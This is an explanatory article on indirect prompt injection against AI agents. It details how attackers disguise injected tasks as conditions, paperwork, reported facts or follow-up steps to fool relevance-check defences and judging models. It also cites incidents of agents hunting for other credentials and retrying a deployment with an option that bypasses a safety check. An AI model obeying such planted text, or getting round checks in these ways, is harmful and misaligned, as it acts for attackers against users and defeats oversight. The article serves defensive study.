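# Adaptive prompt injections disguised as relevant to the user's goal

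## Agents, untrusted text and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as email, payment or web search and reading what they return. Much of this text comes from strangers, and a web page, invoice or hotel review can contain an instruction aimed at the agent. An agent that obeys it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. One family of defences checks whether an instruction or action serves the user's request, and some attackers respond by disguising injections as a necessary step in the user's task.

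### The agent loop

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test task that shows why agents read untrusted text. A user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a file but gives neither the amount nor the account number, so the agent has to open the file to find them. It calls a file-reading tool, gets back the text of the bill, and copies the amount and account number into a call to the payment tool. After receiving a confirmation, it tells the user that the bill is paid.

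He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the loop down formally. In slightly simplified notation, what the model has in front of it at step t is

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are the tool outputs. From Hₜ the model produces its next action, made up of some text or reasoning and a set of tool calls. The tools run, their output joins the context, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no further call. The developer and the user supply s and u, which count as trusted. Outsiders' text enters the context through the o's, such as o₁ in the bill example, which is the file.

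The formula lists s, u and o₁ separately, but a language model receives them as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers wrap each part in role tags that label it as system, user or tool text, and they train models to give tool text less authority, but the tags are themselves part of the sequence.

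In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against a comparison that computer security professionals often make. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats a form entry as a command. There is no equivalent guarantee for a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was, and that builders should plan for the remaining risk.

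*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence that role tags have little effect on how a model represents the role of a text. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probes classified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. It was 85% again when the whole conversation was put inside user tags, which should have marked all of it as user text. The style of the text affected the probes' readings more than its tags did. The case study used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found a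 similar pattern in other models. They also found it for text that sounds like a user but arrives under a tool tag, which is the combination an injection needs.

### Indirect prompt injection

Now suppose that a stranger has added a few lines to the file, below the bill's payee, amount and account number, asking for a second transfer, to his own account. In the crude version, the lines have nothing to do with the bill and tell the assistant to drop what it is doing and send the money. In the disguised version, the stranger claims that the second transfer is connected with the bill.

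Both are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker plants an instruction in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, instead of addressing the agent directly. The user usually doesn't know the instruction is there. The user task is what the user asked for (pay the bill), and the injected task is what the attacker wants (make the other transfer). Reading the injected instruction does no harm in itself, because the agent can ignore it and pay the bill, so it is worth distinguishing the presence of an injection from the success of an attack.

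Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that whether an action such as a bank transfer is an attack depends entirely on who ordered it. One of them went through all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a test suite for web-browsing agents, and managed to construct for each a routine situation in which a genuine user would ask for the same thing. For instance, a user might change the recipient of a recurring payment because their landlord's billing details have changed. A few of the pairings are a stretch (moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 is explained as staying within daily transfer limits), and examples constructed by one person are weak evidence. Still, a defence that looks only at the requested action cannot distinguish a transfer ordered by the user from one ordered by a stranger. Security engineers have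 long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with real authority that someone without authority gets to act on their behalf.

Indirect injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking because both involve getting a model to do something it shouldn't, but only in a jailbreak is the user the adversary. He might ask for instructions for making a weapon and try to talk the model out of refusing. Refusing is usually the right answer, and nobody loses anything by it. With an indirect injection, the user is innocent and still needs his task done. Suppose he asks an agent to pay a bill, and a stranger has added instructions to the file containing it. If the agent stops when it sees those instructions, it protects the money but gives attackers an easy way to keep bills from being paid. The agent can't ignore the file either, because it needs the amount and account number. Researchers call the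 proper aim *task integrity*, which means that the agent finishes the user's task, doesn't carry out the injected one, and works normally when nobody is attacking.

### What the attacker can write, touch and see

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and for indirect injection, researchers mostly agree on what the attacker can change. The attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read while it works, but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt, the model's weights, the software that runs the tools or any defence the operator has installed.

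*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm that the attacker can aim at with those lines. He can get the agent to make a call that the user never asked for, such as the extra transfer. Or he can change what goes into a call that the user did ask for, so that the agent pays the bill into the wrong account.

Papers differ on what the attacker knows and sees. Following a long-standing convention in security research, He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except its secret credentials, and can also watch the agent's behaviour from end to end. The attacker in Ma and colleagues knows in general terms what kinds of defence exist, but not which one he faces or what the user asked for. This attacker sees only his successes, such as payments arriving in his account, and can't tell how many agents read his text and did nothing.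 Ma and colleagues therefore score a planted text by the number of different user requests in which it works, since agents doing many different tasks may read the same doctored hotel review.

That assumption is reasonable for a public web page. It may underestimate the attacker in a case like the bill, because anyone who tampers with a bill can guess that whoever opens it means to pay it. An attacker who can guess the user's task from where the injection appears can invent a connection between the injection and that task.

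Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack uses text that the attacker fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker revises the text to get past a particular defence, using feedback or knowledge of its design. For example, he might rewrite an invoice after the first version wasn't paid. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack. A filter that blocks a single well-known phrase will score perfectly on a test that uses only that phrase. Several teams have since run both kinds of attack on the same defences, and many of the good scores against static attacks fell when the attacks were adaptive.

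### AgentDojo and its three measures

Most of the experiments on this subject run on AgentDojo or on something built from it. It simulates four settings (an office workspace with email and calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with working tools and made-up data. Every setting has a list of user tasks and a list of injected tasks, and the benchmark pairs each of the one with each of the other. The 2024 release had 97 user tasks:

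| Setting | User tasks | Injected tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The number of cases has since grown to 949, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). The whole increase is in the workspace, where Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, lists fourteen injected tasks instead of six. Each is paired with 40 user tasks, so the eight additional tasks make 320 more cases. Some of them came from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government copy of the benchmark, and involve bulk data theft.

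For each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text in a tool output that the agent needs for its task, in a place where a third party could plausibly have written it. After the agent runs, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to check whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

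*Clean utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no injection is present. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user task. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the injected task.

A small hypothetical benchmark pairs each of 10 user tasks with each of 5 injected tasks, which makes 50 attacked cases. The first column below shows how an agent without any defence might perform. The second column shows the same agent after its operator adds an oversensitive filter, which halts the run whenever a tool output looks like an instruction.

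| | No defence | Nervous filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Utility under attack | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Attack success rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

Anyone who reads only the last row will think the filter works very well. The invented numbers are close to real ones. When Debenedetti and colleagues added a similar injection detector to GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from about 58% to 8%. Utility under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%, largely because the detector kept raising false alarms. These figures describe a 2024 model, so only the general pattern is still useful. A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't capable of doing the attacker's task. In the same tests, Command R+ carried out the injected task in under 1% of cases, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack.

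The last two rows need not add up to 100%, since an agent can pay both the bill and the stranger, or neither. When it pays both, He et al. credit it with the user task, but Debenedetti et al. do not, because their definition of utility under attack requires that there be no harmful side effects.

The benchmark has faults, one of which affects the running example. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in the bill-paying task the attacker's text replaces the items and amounts on the bill. An agent then can't pay the bill correctly even if it resists the attack, so the benchmark records a failure that has nothing to do with security. The example used here therefore keeps the bill's own details intact and adds the stranger's lines to them. Some of the benchmark's checks are also too literal. In one Slack task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and it fails if that person's inbox has grown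 by more than one message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired faults of both kinds, the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%.

AgentDojo's tasks are also short, averaging three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which offers a harder successor. Every attack begins and ends within one task, so AgentDojo does not cover the case in *Bad Memory* (2026), where planted text gets into an agent's stored memory and takes effect in a later session. Scores from different versions of AgentDojo are also hard to compare. For the same GPT-4o model and the same stock attack, Inspect Evals gives an attack success rate of 47.7% on the original benchmark and 31.4% on its own version.

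Researchers still use AgentDojo's stock attack. *SecPO* (October 2026) runs the benchmark with both that attack and an adaptive one. The stock attack is a message that pretends to come from the user and asks the agent to do the injected task before the original one. It gives no reason why the original task should need the injected one, and its wording is the same for every pair of tasks. A defence can block it every time without ever having been tested on an injection disguised as relevant to the user's goal, such as one that claims to be part of a bill.

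## How a relevance check decides what serves the user's task

A relevance check compares an instruction or action with the user's task and allows it only if it helps with that task. The judging model, which makes this comparison, can be the agent's own model or a second one. By contrast, the injection detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested estimates whether a piece of text is an attack.

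### From harm to relevance

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, argue that defences should look for instructions that don't serve the user, rather than for harmful ones. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise how to prepare spaghetti carbonara from a restaurant's menu. Someone has added a line to the menu's footer asking for full preparation instructions and a cost breakdown for every dish, including dishes not on the menu. The line isn't dangerous, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests will pass it. But an agent that obeys it gives out information the user didn't request and runs up the user's costs. Jia and colleagues add that users can't trust such an agent, because they can't predict what it will do. A relevance check should reject the line, since the other dishes have nothing to do with carbonara.

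The comparison also helps with actions such as bank transfers, which Siu and colleagues argued can be an attack or a genuine request depending on who ordered them. But users rarely list the steps of a task. The user with the bill doesn't mention opening the file, and an agent that did only what he named would never find the account number. A relevance check therefore has to approve some steps that the user never mentioned. Jia and colleagues' defence, Task Shield, does this with a score.

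### How Task Shield scores an instruction

Jia and colleagues define a *task instruction* as any actionable directive in the conversation, whoever wrote it. A request from the user is one, and so are a step that the agent proposes, a tool call, and a directive in a file that a tool returns. Take an instruction e, one of the user's instructions t, and the conversation so far H. Then

ContributesTo(e, t | H) = True

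if e helps to achieve the goal of t, given H. An instruction is aligned if it contributes to at least one of the user's instructions. A whole conversation is aligned if every instruction on the agent's side is aligned, including tool calls. By this definition, a planted directive in a bill does no damage until the agent adopts it.

A language model decides what counts as helping with the user's task. Whenever a message arrives, the model first lists the task instructions in it. Jia and colleagues tell it to list too much rather than too little, because it never scores an instruction that it leaves off the list. It should extract directives nested in other text, turn questions into instructions, and note where one instruction depends on the result of another. The user's own instructions go into a separate list, the user task set. They need no check because the model judges everything else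 against them.

The judging model then compares each remaining instruction with every member of the user task set and gives each pair a score c between 0 and 1. An essential part of the user's task gets 1, and something that contributes nothing gets 0. Jia and colleagues used a scale instead of a yes or no because many of the steps agents take lie in between. If a user asks for a meeting room, the agent needs to know which rooms are free, so looking that up should score high even though it doesn't book anything. If a user wants the project budget sent to stakeholders but hasn't said where it is, searching the recent files should get a middling score because it is a reasonable attempt that may turn up nothing. A check that gave either step 0 would block ordinary work.

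Task Shield adds up the scores. For a user task set with n members, the total for e is

C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

and the shield treats e as misaligned if C(e) is at or below a threshold, which is zero in the main text of the paper. Suppose the user in the banking example asks for two things: pay the bill in the file, and report the amount. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

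| Instruction or action | Score for "pay the bill" | Score for "report the amount" | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Passes |
| Pay the payee named on the bill | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Passes |
| Crude injection: drop the task and send the stranger money | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Misaligned |

No score can be negative, so a total of zero means that the judging model found no connection with anything the user asked for. This matches the definition, which requires only one contribution, but it lets through an instruction with even the slightest connection. If the stranger words his transfer as a condition for paying the bill and the judging model gives it 0.1, it passes. A higher threshold would catch some of these cases, but it would also block reasonable attempts like the search for the budget. It would also be easier to pass when the user gives more instructions.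 An instruction that scores 0.1 against each of six user instructions has a total of 0.6, but its total would be only 0.1 if the user had given one.

The scoring prompt is stricter than the arithmetic in one respect. Jia and colleagues reserve in-between scores for steps that are necessary or a reasonable attempt, and tell the judging model to give 0 to steps it can't justify as necessary. But the answer template in the same prompt gives 0.5 to an instruction described as related to the conversation but unnecessary, and an instruction with that score would pass easily.

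### Where Task Shield intervenes

Task Shield applies the score at several points. When a tool returns text, the shield scores each directive in it, labelled with the tool and arguments it came from. If a directive fails, the agent still receives the full text, along with feedback that names the misaligned instruction, explains the risk and repeats what the user asked for. The shield also checks the agent's own messages and can make the agent revise them several times. It checks each proposed tool call separately, including its arguments, and blocks any call that fails. For example, an email to Bob should score 0 if the user wanted to write to Alice.

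Jia et al. print the full prompt for Task Shield's tool-call check and explain that the shield prevents misaligned calls from running. He et al. instead describe Task Shield as a prompt that contains the user task, with no step that checks whether the next action follows from it. Jia et al.'s account is more reliable because they are describing their own system.

Checking arguments is harder with the bill than with Alice's email because the user hasn't given an account number. The judging model has to take it from the file, where the stranger has also written text. Jia and colleagues tell the judging model to use the conversation to fill in missing details, but also warn it that information from tools may not be trustworthy. It isn't obvious how a model should follow both pieces of advice when the missing detail is only in a tool output. Jia and colleagues also accept that a tool output can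 legitimately supply whole tasks, as when a user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list.

### Task Shield's results in 2024

Jia and colleagues ran Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judging model, and compared it with older defences. The percentages below are for AgentDojo's standard attack, the strongest of the three they tried.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
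|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.07 | 50.08 | 47.69 |
| Injection detector | 41.24 | 21.14 | 7.95 |
| Restricting tools to those the task needs | 72.16 | 56.28 | 6.84 |
| Repeating the user's request | 84.54 | 67.25 | 27.82 |
| Task Shield | 73.20 | 69.79 | 2.07 |

Across the benchmark's 629 cases, the shield cut successful attacks from 300 (47.69%) to 13 (2.07%). Utility under attack rose by almost twenty points, so the security gain did not come from stopping work. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the attack success rate fell from 27.19% to 2.23%.

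Nine of the 13 attacks that still got past the shield were in the banking setting. Only one was in Slack, although the undefended agent had been easier to hijack there. An unrequested transfer may look more relevant when the user's task is about money, but with so few cases, each run once, this is only a guess.

The main limitation of these 2024 results is that all three attacks were static. A competent judging model should score the stock attack at zero, because it isn't presented as relevant to the user task. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their design is susceptible to adaptive attacks, which they did not test, and that it depends on a capable judging model. The cost of model queries also limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

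### Relevance checks in products

Several companies have since built relevance checks into their software. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of an open-source set of guardrails from Meta. Parker (2025) introduced the User Alignment Critic for Google's Chrome browser in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Brave has an alignment checker for the browsing agent it offers to early testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains a check that replaces most of the prompts asking a programming agent's user to approve an action. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check for developers who build their own agents. It compares each tool call with the user's goal before the call runs.

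These designs differ mainly in what the judging model receives:

| System | What the judging model receives | When it runs | What follows a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | User's instructions, much of the conversation including tool outputs, and the new instruction or call | On tool outputs, agent messages and tool calls | Feedback to the agent; the call doesn't run |
| AlignmentCheck | User's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and its latest action | After each agent action | The run halts |
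| Chrome's critic | User's goal and metadata about the proposed action | After planning, before each action | Veto and feedback; the user can take over after repeated failures |
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | Before actions that simpler rules haven't already allowed | Denial with a reason; the user takes over after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total |
| Brave's checker | System prompt, user's request and the agent model's response | On the agent model's response | A warning; the user must give permission |

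### What the judging model should read

Of the designs in the table, only Task Shield gives the judging model the tool outputs. An attacker whose text reaches the judging model can try to manipulate it as well as the agent, and the companies want to prevent this. Parker explains that Chrome's critic receives no unfiltered web content, so a web page can't poison it directly. The critic has less context than the agent, but its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects. Berschadski (2026) describes the same arrangement in *Future Mode Part 2*.

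The drawback is that the judging model can't trace where values come from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on a computing job called "abc123" when the user never named one. The judging model can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. The same problem arises with the bill. If the user wants it paid and the agent proposes to pay $400 into a certain account, the proposal looks the same to the judging model whether the account belongs to the payee or to the stranger, because the correct number is in the file that the judging model doesn't get.

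The relevance check can approve both payments, block both, or leave the decision to the user. According to Parker, the agent in Chrome tries to pause for the user before a purchase or payment. Anthropic leans towards blocking. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, auto mode blocks the action. A relevance check can therefore catch a call that nobody requested more easily than a changed value in a call that the user requested. Ma and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of harm.

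Meta and Anthropic disagree about whether the judging model should read the agent's reasoning. At Meta, Chennabasappa and colleagues include it because agents often write down why they are doing something, even when the reason is that a website told them to transfer money. Anthropic removes all the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the judge with an excuse, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the check did worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

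I would expect disguised injections to make the agent's reasoning a riskier input than it was for the attacks in Meta's tests.

An agent misled by a planted explanation may restate it, and the judging model then treats the attacker's argument as the agent's own. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can target both models at once and suggest scanning the judging model's input for known injection patterns. Brave also warns that a web page can shape the agent's output to attack the judging model.

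Another option is to give the judging model more context from sources that the attacker doesn't control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic then gave the judging model more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the updated check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This approach would help less with the bill, because the correct account number may not appear anywhere else.

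### Related or authorised

Two judging models with the same information can still reach different verdicts if their developers set different standards. Chennabasappa and colleagues instruct their judging model that an action related to the user's objective is not misaligned, even if it isn't directly aligned, and that doubtful cases should pass. In one sample run, a user asks an agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The judging model approves a visit to the first person's site as a necessary step, then flags a visit to another site that the user never mentioned. Even this lenient standard caught the injected step, because the step had no apparent link to the request.

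Under Anthropic's stricter standard, the user must have authorised an action, however relevant it is to the goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise deleting the copies on a shared server. The stranger's second transfer should fail this standard even if it relates to the bill, because the user asked for only one payment.

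The stricter standard is hard to apply, though. Auto mode's check let through 17% of the dangerous actions in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judging model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judging model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

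A relevance check must also limit false alarms. Auto mode first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. This second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous actions, so the two stages together miss more overstepping cases than the 6.6% the first stage misses alone.

### How well the deployed checks work

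Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on recordings of ten models running AgentDojo with the stock attack. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9% and utility from 47.7% to 43.1%. Because the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't try another route after a false alarm, and the attacker couldn't revise the injected text after a failure. In a live test, utility could therefore be higher and security worse.

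The judging model in that test was Llama 4 Maverick, a large model. Much smaller models also blocked attacks, but they raised so many false alarms that utility dropped severely. In one example, an injection diverted a shopping agent into listing apartments. A judging model with one billion parameters flagged the action, but the reason it gave was that the agent had searched for products, which was what the user wanted. Larger models add delay. In the sample run with the websites, Maverick took about 0.9 seconds to judge the first step and 1.5 seconds for the second.

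Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a figure for how many attacks Chrome's critic stops. Anthropic has published a result for auto mode, which it began making the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode on. But with auto mode off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

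## How an injection passes as a step in the task, and why the judging model accepts it

Task Shield passes any instruction that the judging model connects with the user's request, however loosely. An attacker who knows this only has to invent a reason why the user's task needs his instruction, without hiding it or making it look harmless. In the crude version of the bill, the stranger tells the agent to drop the task and send him money, and the example's made-up score is zero. In the disguised version, he writes that the payee can't credit the bill until a transfer has reached a second account, which is his own. He steals the same money, but the transfer now looks like part of paying the bill.

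### The connections an attacker can claim

In recent experiments, attackers have presented the injected task as a condition of the user's task, part of its paperwork, the obvious response to a reported fact, or a follow-up that completes the job.

A condition is something the agent must supposedly do before it can do what the user asked. *WebTrap* (2026) describes an attack on browser agents that builds a false condition in stages. The first planted text looks like a navigation hint and doesn't reveal the attacker's goal. The next presents that goal as something the agent must finish before returning to the user's task, and the last delivers the goal itself. The attacker gives reasons that fit the page the agent is on, and adds a clause that joins the attacker's goal and the user's into a single task.

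The attacker can also make the injected task look like paperwork, such as a to-do list entry or a required company procedure. He et al. trained a model to write injections, and it sometimes recast the injected task as a note about the state of the work, so that the task no longer looked like an outside instruction. In a test reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), an injection got past a detector by presenting deleting a file as the company's way of logging a calendar change.

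Some disguises contain no instruction. The attacker reports a fact, and the agent works out what to do about it. In one example from He and colleagues, the injected task appears as something people at a meeting agreed was necessary. Another example is a first-person account of work already under way. Neither contains a command, so both can get past defences trained to recognise commands. They could also weaken Task Shield, which scores only the directives it extracts from a tool output. Task Shield would still check any tool call that followed, but by then the reported fact would be part of the context it uses to judge the call.

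An injection disguised as a follow-up step appears when the user's task is finished or nearly finished. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on websites that give real help before attacking the user. In one case, an agent asked to set up a software integration used a working connector from the attacker's site. The site then displayed a notice about a required compatibility update, and the agent loaded the attacker's rule package into the running system, which let the attacker run code there. The agent reported that everything was done.

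If no single claim can connect the attacker's goal to the user's, the attacker can add steps in between. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), which studies text planted in an agent's memory, gives the example of a user who wants a recipe. The agent looks for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, then looks up the user's address to find the closest one, and then sends the address to the attacker's site. Each step follows from the one before. A judging model that compares the last step only with the recipe request should detect the mismatch, but one that also considers the earlier steps may not.

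These disguises tend to be politely worded. The attacks in *Mind the Web* (2025) are written as helpful suggestions, system notices or refinements of the task, and an attacker can post them as comments or run them as paid advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on five web agents.

### Why repeating the user's request doesn't help

Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against it, but the rate rose above 95% when they used an automated search to revise the injections. The successful injection they print was a false condition. It was written as an access policy, and following the steps of its supposed credential check let an outsider into the company's Slack workspace.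 Nasr and colleagues call this technique common, but the 95% covers all the injections the search produced, not only false conditions.

Repeating the user's request helps an agent that has lost track of it, but not one that has accepted a false condition for completing it. That agent makes the second transfer because it is trying to pay the bill, so a reminder to pay the bill gives it no reason to stop and may give it another reason to go ahead. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompts like this and those that worked without them.

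This is indirect evidence about relevance checks, because prompt sandwiching reminds the agent of the task and doesn't judge anything. But a relevance check also relies on the user's goal to tell good actions from bad ones. If the judging model checks whether the transfer serves the goal of paying the bill, the stranger has already supplied a reason to conclude that it does.

### The attacker supplies the facts

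Whether a step helps with a task depends on facts about the world. If an injection includes the claim that the payee can't credit the bill until a second transfer arrives, the judging model should give the transfer a high score if the claim is true, since the transfer is then necessary, and a zero if it is made up. The user's request doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and the injection is the only text in the conversation that addresses it.

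One way to picture the effect is to treat the score as an average over the two possibilities. Task Shield doesn't calculate anything like this, since the judging model just produces a number, but a sensible judge might behave roughly this way. Let p be the probability that the judging model gives to the stranger's premise, and let 0.9 be an invented score for a step that really is necessary. Then

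c(second transfer, pay the bill) = p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0

A judging model that gives the premise a probability of p = 0.1 scores the transfer at 0.09, which passes because the rule accepts any score above zero. To block the transfer, the model has to set p to 0 or give no weight to a stranger's claim as a reason for an action. A threshold of 0.5 would block it here, but with p = 0.8 the score would be 0.72 and the transfer would still pass. The scoring prompt's advice to give 0 to unnecessary steps doesn't help much either, because the stranger claims that the transfer is necessary.

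Outside evidence could bring the score back to zero. What kind of evidence depends on which connection the stranger claims:

| Claimed connection | What the stranger claims about the second transfer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The payee can't credit the bill until it arrives | The payee's published terms, or a call to a number the user already had |
| Paperwork | It is one of the items due under this bill | The contract or purchase order |
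| Reported fact | The payee now collects part of its charges through another account | The account details that the user has on file, confirmed with the payee |
| Follow-up | The bill stays open until it arrives | A receipt showing that the payee has closed the bill |

This evidence is in the conversation only if somebody fetches it. If the agent looks for it in the file, it will find only what the stranger wrote.

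Xu and colleagues deliberately used this gap. Their websites included deadlines, penalties and policy claims that an agent could believe or reject but could not check locally. In one scenario, an agent is handling a travel reimbursement that the company's own approval process is enough to complete, with the money arriving the next day. The attacker's page describes a faster channel that requires a signed letter to an outside mailbox before a four o'clock deadline. The agent really can send the letter, and the attacker has only changed it from optional to required.

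Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated business settings and gave each of three agents up to two attempts in each. The attack succeeded in 71.4% of cases overall, with rates from 60.7% against QwenCode to 85.7% against Codex running GPT-5.5. Four more conventional injection attacks averaged between 19.6% and 32.1%. When the researchers removed only the references to official policy, success fell from 85.7% to 12.5% against Codex and from 67.9% to 41.0% against the third agent, ZCode. Removing the deadline had a smaller but still large effect. The breakdown by type of harm is less reliable, because the paper reports that requests for a signed document worked on every agent in every setting, then describes two of the agents as resisting them.

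The attack relied on earned trust as well as disguise. Before making its demand, each site gave the agent five pieces of correct help, which the agent could check for itself. Against Codex, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of settings without that help and 85.7% with it. A rival attack that fits its wording to the page but doesn't build trust succeeded in 23.2% of settings, and in 32.1% when the same five pieces of help were added. It took both the disguise and the earned trust to get most agents to act. Because the source had been right about things the agents could check, they trusted it on things they couldn't check.

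An attacker needs to know a lot to write such a page, including the steps of the task, what the agent will search for and whose authority it will respect. But getting an agent to read the page may not be hard. When Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of their help pages on the public web, ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and followed it in 43.

They didn't test a relevance check as a defence, so their figures only show how well the disguise works on agents. The figures are still relevant to designs like Task Shield, in which Jia and colleagues used the same model as both agent and judge, because a premise that convinces the model in one role may well convince it in the other.

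### Useful is not the same as authorised

Suppose the stranger's claim is true, and the payee does require a transfer to a second account. The transfer would help pay the bill, but the user still hasn't agreed to it. He might prefer to dispute the charge, pay by cheque or find out why the payee has two accounts.

Even when nobody is attacking, an agent can take an action that helps with the task but isn't permitted. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Neither agent was misled about the facts, but both lacked permission for what they did. Because both actions would have moved the user's task forward, a judging model that checked only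 for relevance could reasonably have given them high scores.

Xu and colleagues ask whether a sensitive action originates with the user or a system rule, whether the task can be completed safely without it, and whether whoever originated it has permission to order it. The stranger's transfer fails all three tests. It originates with him, the agent can pay the bill without it, and nobody has given him the right to order payments from the user's account. Checking facts only partly answers these questions. When the researchers told the agents to match identifiers against a trusted registry, the attack still succeeded in 12.5% of settings on ZCode and 17.9% on Codex, because a genuine identifier doesn't show that anyone has authorised the operation.

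A judging model can't easily consider authority apart from usefulness, because ordinary requests don't separate the two neatly. Someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill also implicitly authorises the small steps this requires, such as opening the file. People infer permission from necessity, at least for minor and expected steps, which is why a false condition is such a good disguise. If the judging model accepts that the second transfer is necessary, it can conclude that the user's request covers it.

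Anthropic's check does cover authority, but it has a similar weakness. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from stretching a user's real words to cover an action the user hadn't mentioned. The company says the judging model finds "approval-shaped evidence" but doesn't check whether the approval extends to everything the action would affect. The user's request to pay the bill is such evidence for any payment the stranger can link to the bill. The problem is worse when a request leaves the choice of action to outside content, because the user has then approved an action without knowing what it is.

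### When the judging model reads the attacker's text

A false premise can mislead even a judging model that reasons correctly. An attacker can also try to disrupt the model's reasoning by planting text that changes the verdict regardless of the merits. This works only if the text reaches the judging model, as it does in Task Shield.

Most experiments on this come from a different setting, where language models grade essays, code or other models' answers. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested two kinds of attack. One targeted the judge's decision and succeeded more than 30% of the time. The other targeted the judge's written justification and also had a notable effect. Auditing a relevance check by reading its explanations may therefore be unreliable, because an attacker who can change the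 verdict may be able to change the reasons as well.

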